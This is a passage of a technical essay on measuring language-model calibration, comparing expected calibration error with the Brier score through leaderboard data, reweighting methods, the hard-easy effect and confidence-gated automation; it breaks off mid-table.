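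In reply, adamk and colleagues argue that if a safety problem shrinks as models become more capable, developers will reduce it anyway, so safety researchers can do more good elsewhere. They call this a "Bitter Lesson" argument, after the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods which exploit growing computing power tend to overtake the alternatives. They also think safety researchers may have little computing power if AI comes to automate AI research, and don't want them to use it on goals that amount to raising intelligence. Hendrycks and Mazeika similarly told researchers who wanted to advance capabilities in order to study safety that plenty of other people were already advancing them.

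This reply holds only if the improvement continues and is large enough, and a correlation establishes neither. If error rates fell from 10.0% to 9.9% to 9.8% as models grew, the rank correlation with capability would be perfect, but the problem would remain. adamk and colleagues note that correlations change. For example, TruthfulQA scores appeared to correlate less with scale among weaker models than among stronger ones.

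They also limit their criticism to benchmarks that researchers try to optimise. Diagnostic benchmarks, which test whether a model has reached a certain threshold, may follow capability without causing the same problem. A Brier score could be used this way, for example to check whether a model's answers and probabilities are good enough for a particular job.

*The Sweet Lesson*, a later essay, instead uses Sutton's observation to argue that solutions to AI safety should improve with more computing power. One of its examples is debate, in which longer arguments between AI assistants are meant to give people more confidence that the assistants are honest. Similarly, adamk and colleagues describe the ideal as training that makes as many safety properties as possible improve with capability.

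If developers found such a method for calibration and all adopted it, calibration error would start to follow capability. By the standard of Ren and colleagues, this would be a success, and researchers could turn to other problems. But calibration error would then be open to safetywashing too, and would lose some or all of this advantage over the Brier score.

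## Is calibration error itself independent of accuracy?

Calibration error is not generally independent of accuracy. ECE cannot be smaller than the difference between a model's average confidence and its accuracy. So if several overconfident models report similar confidence, the more accurate ones tend to have a lower ECE, even if their confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This happens on *Humanity's Last Exam*, where accuracy and RMS calibration error have a correlation of −0.83 across 53 models. On easier tests the correlation can disappear.

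### A minimum set by average confidence

If we average the gaps in ECE without taking absolute values, opposite errors can cancel, so the result can only be smaller in size. It equals the model's overall accuracy a minus its average confidence c̄. Therefore

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |acc_b − conf_b| ≥ |a − c̄|.

ECE is at least |c̄ − a|, the gap between mean confidence c̄ and accuracy a, and it equals this minimum when all the bins err in the same direction. A model that is overconfident in every bin therefore has an ECE of exactly c̄ − a. RMS calibration error is never below ECE, so it has the same minimum.

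Suppose every model gives 90% confidence to every answer, so confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model with 10% accuracy then has an ECE of 0.8, one with 50% accuracy has 0.4, and one with 80% accuracy has 0.1. The ECE reaches 0 at 90% accuracy and rises again to 0.1 for a model that is always right.

Yang and colleagues extend this to confidence that varies. As in their argument about the Brier score, they compare two models that differ only in how often they are right. Let μ₁ be the average confidence of both models on their right answers and μ₀ that on their wrong ones. Average confidence is then aμ₁ + (1 − a)μ₀. If both models are overconfident in every bin, subtracting accuracy gives

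ECE = μ₀ − a(1 − μ₁ + μ₀).

Each extra point of accuracy lowers ECE by 1 − (μ₁ − μ₀) points. In the earlier example with 90% and 60% confidence, μ₁ is 0.84 and μ₀ is 0.78, so each point of accuracy lowers ECE by 0.94 points. ECE is 0.31 at 50% accuracy and 0.12 at 70%. If confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, μ₁ − μ₀ would be larger and the effect would be weaker.

Real models also differ in how confident they are. Let β be the slope of average confidence against accuracy across a set of models. If all the models are overconfident in every bin, the slope of ECE against accuracy is β − 1. ECE is then uncorrelated with accuracy only if β is 1, meaning average confidence rises point for point with accuracy. If confidence rises more slowly, more accurate models tend to have a lower ECE. If all the models are underconfident in every bin, the slope is 1 − β, so the effect is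 reversed.

Accuracy alone doesn't determine calibration error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the extreme case of a model that is always right but reports 0% confidence, so its calibration error is 100%. In practice, the relationship between the two depends on how models set their confidence.

### The Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard

Scale AI, the data company that built the exam with the Center for AI Safety, publishes a leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*. In November 2026 it gave both accuracy and RMS calibration error for 53 models. Their accuracies ran from 2.7% to 54.8% and their errors from 20 to 89 percentage points. Calculated from these figures, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is −0.83, with a 95% interval from about −0.90 to −0.73 if we treat the models as independent. The rank correlation is −0.86. The best-fitting straight line, in percentage points, is

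RMS calibration error ≈ 84 − 1.02 × accuracy.

A group of models that reported 84% confidence on every answer would produce almost the same line. The correlation is −0.79 across the 33 models on the *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard of August 2025, so the result doesn't depend on the newest models.

Using the same measure, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of only 20.1% for chat models on MMLU. In their sign convention, a positive figure means that more accurate models score better, so the leaderboard's rank correlation would be 86%. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026), a study of factual knowledge in language models, also found that more accurate models generally had lower calibration error. The paper calls this pattern concerning because it suggests that the gains come from accuracy rather than from better-judged confidence.

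The leaderboard also has large exceptions:

| Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Error predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|
| 46.5% | 20 | 36 |
| 46.4% | 51 | 36 |
| 21.6% | 72 | 62 |
| 20.3% | 34 | 63 |
| 19.4% | 65 | 64 |
| 19.2% | 39 | 64 |
| 19.0% | 44 | 64 |

Two models with practically the same accuracy can thus differ by 30 points or more in calibration error. The minimum derived above partly explains this difference. A model with 46.5% accuracy and an error of 20 can't have reported much more than 67% confidence on average. A model with nearly the same accuracy but an error of 51 could have reported nearly 100% confidence on every answer.

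The model with 20.3% accuracy and an error of 34 is OpenAI's o3. Its low error surprised Scale AI's researchers, so *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares o3 with three other OpenAI models and calculates what each model's error would have been if its confidences had been random numbers between 0 and 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | RMS calibration error | Error with random confidence |
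|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 45 |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 39 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 36 |

o3 was barely better than random. It had a lower error than the other models because it spread its confidence almost evenly from 0% to 100%, and Han and colleagues saw no clear link between its confidence and its accuracy. The last column is also informative. Random numbers contain no information about any answer, yet their error falls from 45 to 36 as accuracy rises from 8% to 20%.

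For three of the models, the published error is two or three points smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. A true RMS calibration error can't be smaller than that gap, so the published errors are probably slightly too low, though not by enough to explain the correlation.

Han and colleagues repeated the test on GSM8k, a set of simple maths problems that all four models nearly always solve. There o1 reported 100% confidence on average, was right 96.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 4. On the hard exam its error was 83, although its average confidence was only seven points lower. o3 had the highest error on GSM8k, at 24, because it reported only 84% confidence. When the models were asked to explain their confidence as well as their answer, o3's error fell to 9 and its accuracy barely changed.

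Miscalibration on this exam makes up a sixth of the Risk Index published by the Center for AI Safety. If a new model followed the fitted line, 12 more points of accuracy would lower its index by about 2, without any work on calibration. A separate calibration measure was supposed to exclude this kind of improvement.

### Questions that earlier models got wrong

The exam's method of selecting questions probably strengthens the correlation. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, contributors first tried each question on several leading models. A question went forward only if the models failed it or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. Contributors logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed and went to human reviewers.

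Such a filter can make a calibrated model look badly calibrated. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 70% confidence each and gets 70 right. If we keep only the 30 it missed, its accuracy drops to 0%, its confidence is still 70%, and its calibration error is 0.70. (On a second attempt it would get a few right by chance, which is why the exam's first results were low but not zero.)

A later model might get 80 of the original 100 questions right, with 80% confidence on every question, and make all 20 of its mistakes among the same 30. On the filtered test it would get 10 of 30 right, or 33%, and its calibration error would be 0.47. Both models are perfectly calibrated on the full set, but the more accurate one has the lower error on the filtered set because the filter removed only some of its right answers and all of the other model's.

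This should affect newer models less, and the leaderboard is consistent with that. The correlation is −0.79 among the 35 models below 20% accuracy, but only −0.48 among the 18 models above 20%, with an interval from about −0.77 to −0.01, even though the accuracies of those 18 cover a wider range. Fifteen of the 18 were added to the leaderboard after August 2025, when the set of questions was already final. The correlation may also be weaker because the newer models differ more in how they state their confidence, and these figures can't separate the two explanations.

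Accuracy and calibration error would tend to be correlated on a very hard test even without a filter. A model with 5% accuracy can be underconfident by at most 5 points on average but overconfident by up to 95. Nearly all miscalibration at that level is overconfidence, which shrinks as accuracy rises unless confidence rises too.

### Comparing models at equal accuracy

Yang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between accuracy gaps and ECE gaps across 40 combinations, made up of eight pairs of model configurations on five datasets. The two configurations differed in size in three pairs and in thinking mode or reasoning effort in the other five. Because the same eight pairs recur on every dataset, the published interval probably understates the uncertainty.

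They conclude that raw comparisons of ECE are unfair when accuracy differs, and they propose three alternatives:

- **Instance-aligned:** use only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. This typically kept 78% of the questions.
- **Distribution-aligned:** keep all the answers, but give the more accurate model's right answers less weight and its wrong answers more, until its weighted accuracy equals the other model's.
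- **Candidate-aligned:** pool the answers of both models and ask each model how likely every answer in the pool is to be right.

The choice can change the winner. For the stated confidence of two Qwen2.5 models on TriviaQA, they obtained these results:

| Comparison | ECE of the 7B model (41.4% accuracy) | ECE of the 72B model (71.7% accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Instance-aligned | 0.270 | 0.276 |
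| Distribution-aligned | 0.328 | 0.400 |
| Candidate-aligned | 0.284 | 0.186 |

The larger model does clearly better than the smaller one in the raw comparison. The two perform almost equally on shared outcomes, but the larger model does worse after reweighting and better again when both models evaluate the same answers.

Yang and colleagues call it a ranking reversal when an adjusted comparison favours a different model from the raw one. Depending on the method, reversals occurred in up to 53% of comparisons between small and large models and up to 65% of those between thinking and non-thinking modes, though in some settings there were none. Counting both ECE and the Brier score, 265 of the 720 comparisons (37%) reversed. Only 122 of the 265 kept their direction in at least 95% of random resamples of the questions. Reversals were much more common when the two accuracies differed by more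 than ten points.

Even in the raw results, the more accurate model doesn't always have the lower ECE. On FreshQA, another set of factual questions, the outcome depended on how the researchers obtained the confidence:

| Models | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE from repeated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B → 72B | 21.4% → 38.7% | 0.533 → 0.423 | 0.244 → 0.299 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | 32.1% → 49.3% | 0.507 → 0.329 | 0.141 → 0.235 |
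| GPT-OSS 20B → 120B | 40.1% → 47.8% | 0.478 → 0.372 | 0.183 → 0.265 |

All three larger models were better calibrated when they stated their confidence, but worse when confidence meant how often a model repeated its answer. Larger models may repeat their wrong answers more consistently, which would raise this kind of confidence faster than accuracy.

### What reweighting measures

Yang and colleagues recommend the distribution-aligned comparison as the default. To lower a model's accuracy from a to a target t, they multiply the weight of each right answer by t/a and the weight of each wrong answer by (1 − t)/(1 − a).

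For example, a model that gives 100 answers with 90% confidence each and gets 90 right is perfectly calibrated. Reweighting the answers to 50% accuracy means counting each right answer as 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 of an answer and each wrong one as 0.5/0.1 = 5 answers, so that each group has a total weight of 50. Confidence is still 90%, so the reweighted ECE is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

Suppose the other model is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence. It is also perfectly calibrated, and its ECE stays at 0, so the method ranks it far ahead of an equally well-calibrated model that is right more often. If we instead reweighted the weaker model up to 90% accuracy, its ECE would be 0.4 and the stronger model would rank ahead. The ranking depends on which accuracy we choose for the comparison.

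Reweighting miscalibrates any calibrated model that is ever uncertain, even if its confidence varies. It multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the same factor at every level of confidence, here 1/9. At 90% confidence, odds of 9 to 1 become 1 to 1, or 50%. At 99%, odds of 99 to 1 become 11 to 1, or 92%.

The reweighted ECE is the ECE a model would have if it were right less often but its confidence on right and wrong answers were distributed as before. If the model is then overconfident in every bin, its reweighted ECE is tμ₁ + (1 − t)μ₀ − t, where t is the lowered accuracy and μ₁ and μ₀ are the model's mean confidence on right and wrong answers. Because t is the same for both models, the comparison depends only on μ₁ and μ₀. It can reveal a model that is very confident even when wrong, but it doesn't test whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

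Yang and colleagues justify the weights by analogy with medical and social research. When a treated group and an untreated group differ in age, researchers can reweight one group to match the ages in the other. Here the choice of model corresponds to the treatment, and correctness corresponds to age. They state that this requires confidence to be comparable when accuracy changes, both among right answers and separately among wrong ones. The calibrated model in the example violates this assumption because it would lower its confidence on harder questions. Correctness also differs from age because it results from the model's own work, and calibration is the relation between correctness and confidence.

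Selecting questions by their outcome causes a similar distortion in the instance-aligned comparison. Suppose the model with 90% accuracy correctly answers every question that the model with 50% accuracy does. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 50 and both are wrong on 10, so each model's accuracy on these 60 is 83%. The stronger model's ECE becomes 0.07 and the weaker one's 0.33. Two perfectly calibrated models thus get opposite rankings from the two methods that Yang and colleagues suggest checking against each other.

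The candidate-aligned comparison avoids this because both models judge the same answers, just as rain forecasters predict the same days. A model whose judgements of the pooled answers are calibrated still has an ECE of zero. But the comparison measures how well a model judges a mixture of its own and another model's answers, which may differ from how well it judges its own answers alone.

Yang and colleagues present all three as diagnostic tools to read together, and they still call ECE a meaningful summary for one model on one set of predictions. Their reweighting is also more reasonable for the many models whose confidence hardly changes with difficulty.

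### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists found in the 1970s that people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in 11 language models tested on six sets of questions. On average the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but they were underconfident on the easiest sets. The researchers attribute the effect to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy, which makes it change less than accuracy does when questions become harder or easier.

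The LifeEval test varies difficulty without changing the kind of question. It gives a model an American's sex and current age and asks for the person's likely age at death. It also asks how confident the model is that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the real probability for every guess. For the one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the real chance was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, their average confidence was 80.5% and the real chance was 92.0%. Between the one-year and 20-year margins, the real chance rose by 82 points while confidence rose by only 46.

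Michael and colleagues also measured how many points overconfidence rose for each extra point of difficulty. A model that fully adjusted its confidence for difficulty would score 0, and one that ignored difficulty would score 1.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Overconfidence added per point of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.17 |
| Six chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.73 |
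| Claude Haiku 3 (a chat model) | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

The reasoning models were hardly more accurate than the chat models, but their ECE was only a quarter as large. Even the best possible guesses would average just 56.8% on LifeEval, so accuracy can't explain a difference of this size. Claude Haiku 3 behaved almost exactly like a model with constant confidence, the case where calibration error depends most directly on accuracy.

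Some models may have memorised the life tables. A check of their written reasoning found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of o3's. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, showed strong signs in only one of its 751 answers, and its ECE was 0.037 on the 692 answers with no signs at all. Claude Haiku 3 had an ECE of 0.270 on its answers without signs, so memorisation doesn't explain the whole difference.

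In HaluEval, another of the six sets, accuracy didn't differ between models because they all rated the same prewritten answers, 52% of which were right, instead of giving their own. ECE still ranged from 0.02 for o3 to 0.45 for Claude Sonnet 4. Calibration error therefore contains information that accuracy doesn't, even though the two can be strongly correlated where accuracy varies.

### When accuracy affects calibration error

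The other four sets show how the correlation depends on difficulty. The figures below come from the results Michael and colleagues published for the same 11 models on each set.

| Question set | Range of accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy | Correlation of accuracy with ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 29–97% | +25 points | −0.93 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false questions) | 69–86% | +10 points | −0.58 |
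| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 84–99% | −12 points | −0.08 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 91–98% | −5 points | +0.09 |

The more accurate models had a lower ECE where the models were overconfident on average, but accuracy and ECE showed no clear relationship where they were underconfident. With only eleven models, the margin of error on the correlation is wide, from about −0.65 to 0.55 for SAT-EN, but the contrast with the logic puzzles is clear. On SAT-EN, o3 was right 97.7% of the time with only 76% average confidence, so its ECE was 0.22. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.8% of the time with 86% average confidence, and its ECE was 0.12.

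ECE can also differ greatly between models that are nearly always right. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.123 for Llama 3.1 70B at 95.7% accuracy, and 0.039 for Llama 3.3 70B at 95.0%.

Calibration error can be independent of accuracy across a wide range of ability if confidence follows accuracy closely. Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between the two among base models that answered in a word or a sentence. Their theory predicts good calibration in these settings.

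Ren and colleagues prefer calibration error for its independence from accuracy, but that independence holds only on some tests. It is most likely to fail when models state their confidence in words on questions that most of them find hard, because their confidence then stays high while accuracy varies widely. Humanity's Last Exam meets both conditions. A lower calibration error there could mean that a model answers more questions correctly, that it reports lower confidence on everything, or that it has become better at recognising its mistakes. Reporting average confidence and accuracy next to the error helps to distinguish the first two explanations, but identifying the third requires a measure of discrimination.

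## What can a low calibration error hide?

A model can have a low calibration error even when its confidence gives almost no information about which answers are correct. In the extreme case, a model that reports its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero.

### Choosing which answers to check

Suppose a model has given 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right, and a reviewer has time to check and correct 200. Forecaster A gives every answer 70% confidence. Forecaster B gives 85% confidence to 800 answers, of which 640 (80%) are right, and 40% to the other 200, of which 60 (30%) are right. B is overconfident by 5 percentage points on the first group and by 10 on the second.

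| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.06 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.04 |
| Top-label Brier score | 0.21 | 0.174 |
| Errors found in 200 checks | about 60 | 140 |
| Accuracy after correction | about 76% | 84% |

With A, the reviewer has no reason to check one answer before another, so 200 checks find about a fifth of the 300 errors. With B, the reviewer checks the 200 answers at 40% confidence and finds nearly half of the errors. A still has the lower ECE, but B has the lower Brier score because its overconfidence adds only 0.004 while its resolution subtracts 0.04.

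B's calibration error is also easy to fix. Replacing 85% with 80% and 40% with 30% brings its ECE to zero and leaves the reviewer with the same 200 answers to check. Rescaling can't help A, because every answer would get the same new number.

A does have one advantage. Its confidence correctly implies 300 errors in total, while B's implies only 240. The level of confidence matters for some decisions, as Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, explain for models that estimate whether an attempt at a maths problem will succeed. Picking the best of several attempts requires only the right order. Deciding how many attempts to make requires the right probability. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a chance C of at least one success is

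log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

Reaching a 95% chance of at least one success takes 5 independent attempts if each has a 50% chance of success, and 14 if each has a 20% chance. If the estimate is 50% but the true chance is 20%, five attempts will produce a success only 67% of the time. A constant estimate would assign the same number of attempts to easy and hard problems.

### Meeting the target with a single number

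In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) compared the average-accuracy forecaster with real recalibration techniques. They measured an image classifier's accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet pictures. On 40,000 others, they replaced every confidence with that accuracy and divided the remaining probability equally among the other 999 categories, a method they call mean replacement. Two of the techniques they compared it with, histogram binning and isotonic regression, learn a correction from how often predictions at each confidence level came true.

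| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Multiclass Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.227 |
| Temperature tuning | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.220 |
| Histogram binning | 82.0% | 0.051 | 0.272 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.8% | 0.045 | 0.241 |
| Mean replacement | 85.1% | 0.002 | 0.275 |

Mean replacement has by far the lowest ECE, even though it uses no information about individual pictures. Its ECE is the difference between the classifier's accuracy on the two sets of pictures, which is usually below one percentage point when the sets are this large. Mean replacement doesn't change the classifier's answers, so a paper that reported only accuracy and ECE would present it as the best of the five methods.

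The trick shows up in the Brier score, which rises from 0.227 to 0.275. But part of that rise comes from dividing the leftover probability equally, which also discards the classifier's information about its second and third choices. The published figures don't separate this loss from the rest of the rise. Chidambaram and Ge got the same pattern with five other combinations of classifier and image set, with an ECE of at most 0.0034 and a worse Brier score every time. They point out that several influential papers, including the one by Guo and colleagues, rely mainly on accuracy and ECE in their main text. They don't dispute those papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed.

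Ordinary training can drift towards mean replacement, in which every forecast becomes the average success rate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers rewarded a language model for accurate forecasts of its own success at simulated tasks. The model went on to succeed after 20.1% of the forecasts it made early in the tasks. Under four versions of the reward, the ECE of these early forecasts fell from 0.277 to between 0.051 and 0.133, and their Brier score fell from 0.229 to between 0.137 and 0.157. A constant forecast of 20.1% would have had a Brier score of 0.161, so learning the average success rate could account for roughly three-quarters or more of the improvement in Brier score. The model's AUROC also rose by 0.05 to 0.10, which shows that it learned something about individual cases too.

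Calibration can improve while discrimination gets worse. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model to state its confidence more accurately on maths problems, then tested it on eight sets of other questions. ECE fell from 0.469 to 0.255 at almost the same accuracy, but AUROC fell from 65.7% to 61.2%. The Brier score still improved, from 0.452 to 0.292, because the model had been so overconfident that the gain in calibration outweighed the loss in discrimination. Further training with Damani and colleagues' reward for accurate confidence then brought ECE down to 0.182 and AUROC up to 71.3%, so developers don't have to sacrifice discrimination to improve calibration.

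*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) compares two training methods that usually reached similarly low ECE. With few labelled answers, one of them had a worse AUROC, apparently because it had learned little beyond the model's average accuracy.

### Three sources of confidence on the same questions

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a case where ECE and the Brier score rank three sources of confidence in exactly opposite orders. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three sets of factual questions and three of maths problems. Each combination of model and question set had 500 questions, of which they kept 100 for the final test. The sources were:

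- **Stated confidence:** the model picked one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". The researchers converted the labels to probabilities and recalibrated them separately for each combination.
- **Agreement:** the model answered each question ten times, and the researchers measured how far the answers agreed.
- **Internal probe:** the probe read the model's activations before it answered and predicted whether the ten answers would disagree.

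Ghosh and colleagues preregistered a prediction that agreement would be the best calibrated and stated confidence the worst. Across all the test questions, the three ECEs were between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. But they covered different sets of questions, because not every source was usable in every case. For example, the one base model used almost only two of the five labels, so they excluded its stated confidence. That left 842 questions with all three sources, all from the four chat models, which had answered 28% of them correctly.

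| Source | ECE | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.0366 | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
| Internal probe | 0.0500 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 |
| Agreement | 0.0704 | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 |

The uncertainty term is 0.202 in every row, so the Brier scores can differ only through calibration and resolution. Stated confidence beats agreement by 0.006 on the calibration term but loses by 0.032 on resolution, about five times as much. ECE reflects only the calibration difference, and makes it look larger because it doesn't square the gaps. A constant forecast of 28% would have had the best ECE, 0, and the worst Brier score, 0.202.

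Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the average accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations that supplied the 842 questions, it never exceeded 50% after recalibration. Recalibration pulls any weak signal toward the average in this way. If answers labelled "certain" are right 30% of the time and answers labelled "mostly guessing" are right 26% of the time, the recalibrated confidences are 30% and 26%. Both match how often the answers are right, but they are too close together to help much in telling right answers from wrong ones.

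Even a resolution of 0.0316 may overstate how well the confidence labels separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Recalibration was separate for each combination of model and question set, so the recalibrated confidence also reflects which models and question sets had higher accuracy, regardless of the label on a particular answer. Ghosh and colleagues report that the correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose from 0.09 to 0.83 after recalibration, mostly for this reason.

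The low ECE also hides how much stated confidence depended on the wording of the request. When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 100 instead of a label, 87% of the responses were 90 or higher, and the numbers had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with the labels.

These results come from small models of a single family and ten of the thirty combinations. The comparison is also a little unfair to the probe, which was trained to predict disagreement between answers rather than correctness. Agreement was the most informative source, but it takes about ten times as much computation.

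### How much work can a model do unchecked?

Resolution has a practical value that *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* measures directly. A company might act on a model's confident answers and send the rest to a person. If the accepted answers must be at least 95% correct, how many can it accept? In the study, a model with two billion parameters answered 10,705 questions, nearly all of them about a given passage of text, and got 81% right. The researchers then compared several ways of assigning confidence:

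| Source of confidence | ECE | Resolution | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling | Accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 0.22 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 62.1% |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.11 | 0.051 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 15.4% |
| Laya, a separate decision model | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.2% |
| Same model as judge | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.5% |
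| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0% |

The probe had the worst ECE in this table, but it was the only confidence source that allowed most answers to be accepted without human review. The errors among those accepted answers amounted to about 3% of the whole workload. Of the answers left for a person to check, 43% were wrong, so human effort went where it was needed. Stated confidence took only eight different values, and no threshold on it selected a set of answers that was at least 90% correct.

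The probe was underconfident, partly because its training gave less weight to right answers. A standard rescaling that kept the answers in the same order cut its ECE from 0.22 to 0.006. After rescaling, every other method also had an ECE of 0.02 or less, so calibration error hardly differed between a method that automated 62% of the work and one that automated none.

The unscaled Brier score would also have misled the company. The probe scored 0.16, the same as a constant forecast of the average accuracy, because its calibration term of 0.07 offset its resolution of 0.064. The Brier score ranked the probe first only after rescaling. Resolution is also a limited guide to automation. The probability of the answer's words had four-fifths of the probe's resolution but allowed only a quarter as much automation, because the amount that can be automated under a strict accuracy target depends only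 on the most confident answers.

On six sets of questions from other sources, the model's accuracy was 65%. The probe needed a new threshold to meet the 95% accuracy target, but with one it could still automate 21% of the answers, compared with at most 0.4% for any other method. At the old threshold of 0.5, which had given 95% accuracy on the original questions, 88% of accepted answers were right. A company that monitored only how well the probe ranked answers would have missed this drop.

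The size of the probe's lead may not hold for larger models, whose stated confidence might be more informative than this small model's. Both authors work for Egen AI, the consulting company that funded the study.

### Weak subjects behind a good average

Calibration errors in different subjects can also cancel out. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to 500 history answers, of which 90% are right, and to 500 chemistry answers, of which 50% are right. Its overall ECE is zero, but its ECE within each subject is 0.20. A chemist who trusts the overall figure will expect 30% of the chemistry answers to be wrong, when 50% are.

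*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports that Jev, a model built to make decisions rather than write text, had an overall ECE of 0.020, but an ECE of 0.039 in the median category of request and 0.077 in the worst. Some of this gap is expected, because chance alone produces a higher ECE in small groups.

Averages can hide uneven discrimination in the same way. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) covers 33 language models on 1,500 MMLU questions. One model had an overall AUROC of 0.71, but it scored 0.89 on applied subjects and 0.49 on natural science, where its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

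### Should a safety benchmark ignore discrimination?

Defenders of calibration error can accept all these findings and still prefer it for a safety benchmark. In Plaut and colleagues' tests, more accurate models tended to discriminate better, so a measure that rewarded discrimination would partly reward capability. On this argument, leaving out resolution is an advantage of ECE.

Some later work supports the premise. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) argues that how well one can tell one's right answers from wrong ones depends heavily on ability at the task. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that more capable models were better at predicting how well they would do on new tasks.

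Other results are less favourable. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Newer and larger models generally had no better AUROC than older and smaller ones. AUROC trended upward only in the Claude family, and most Claude models still scored below several Llama and GPT models. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of long tasks, the most successful model also had the best AUROC midway through, but AUROC didn't follow success among the middle-ranked models. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a small test with 108 trials per model, GPT-5 had the best AUROC (0.92) and GPT-5 nano the worst (0.64), below the older GPT-4.1 nano (0.87).

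The premise therefore looks stronger for multiple-choice answers that a model has already given, which Plaut and colleagues tested, than for forecasts made before or during a task. Where discrimination doesn't improve with capability, the argument for leaving it out becomes a reason for safety researchers to measure it separately, because it is another useful property that general progress may not deliver.

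The level of confidence matters in its own right, as a second experiment by Barkan and colleagues illustrates. They offered models programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that a model could complete half of them. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more after experiencing some failures, although their AUROC rose only slightly. They had mainly become more cautious and declined more contracts. But caution would have earned nothing if the models had been unable to tell which contracts they were more likely to complete. A perfectly calibrated model that gave every contract a 50% chance would have had no basis for choosing between them and would have broken even on average.

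A benchmark that scores only calibration error leaves developers free to aim for a model that reports the same confidence on every question. On the *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, one model has 46.4% accuracy and an RMS calibration error of 51 points. If its developer trained it to report 46% on every question, the error would drop to almost zero, and the model's Risk Index would improve by about 8.5 points. Users would benefit because they would no longer see high confidence on answers that are wrong more than half the time. But a user who checks every answer with confidence below 90% would have to check all of them.

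## How much does a calibration error depend on how it is estimated?

Grouping the same answers differently can make a model's calibration error several times larger or smaller. On a small test, even a perfectly calibrated model will appear miscalibrated. The Brier score has neither problem because it is an average over individual answers. These problems complicate Ren and colleagues' claim that calibration error has the better signal-to-noise ratio.

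### Why calibration error needs groups

ECE compares confidence with the frequency of right answers, which can only be measured over a group of answers. The effect of one forecast on ECE therefore depends on all the others, as Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*. Suppose a model raises its confidence in a right answer from 70% to 75%. The squared error of that answer falls from 0.09 to 0.0625, regardless of the model's other answers. ECE falls if the other answers in the same bin make the model underconfident there, but rises if they make it overconfident.

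Researchers who use bins must also assume that answers with similar confidence have similar accuracy. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that without some assumption, no method can reliably estimate the squared calibration error from a finite sample.

### Moving one bin edge

Suppose a model gives 40 answers at four levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
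|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| 0.78 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
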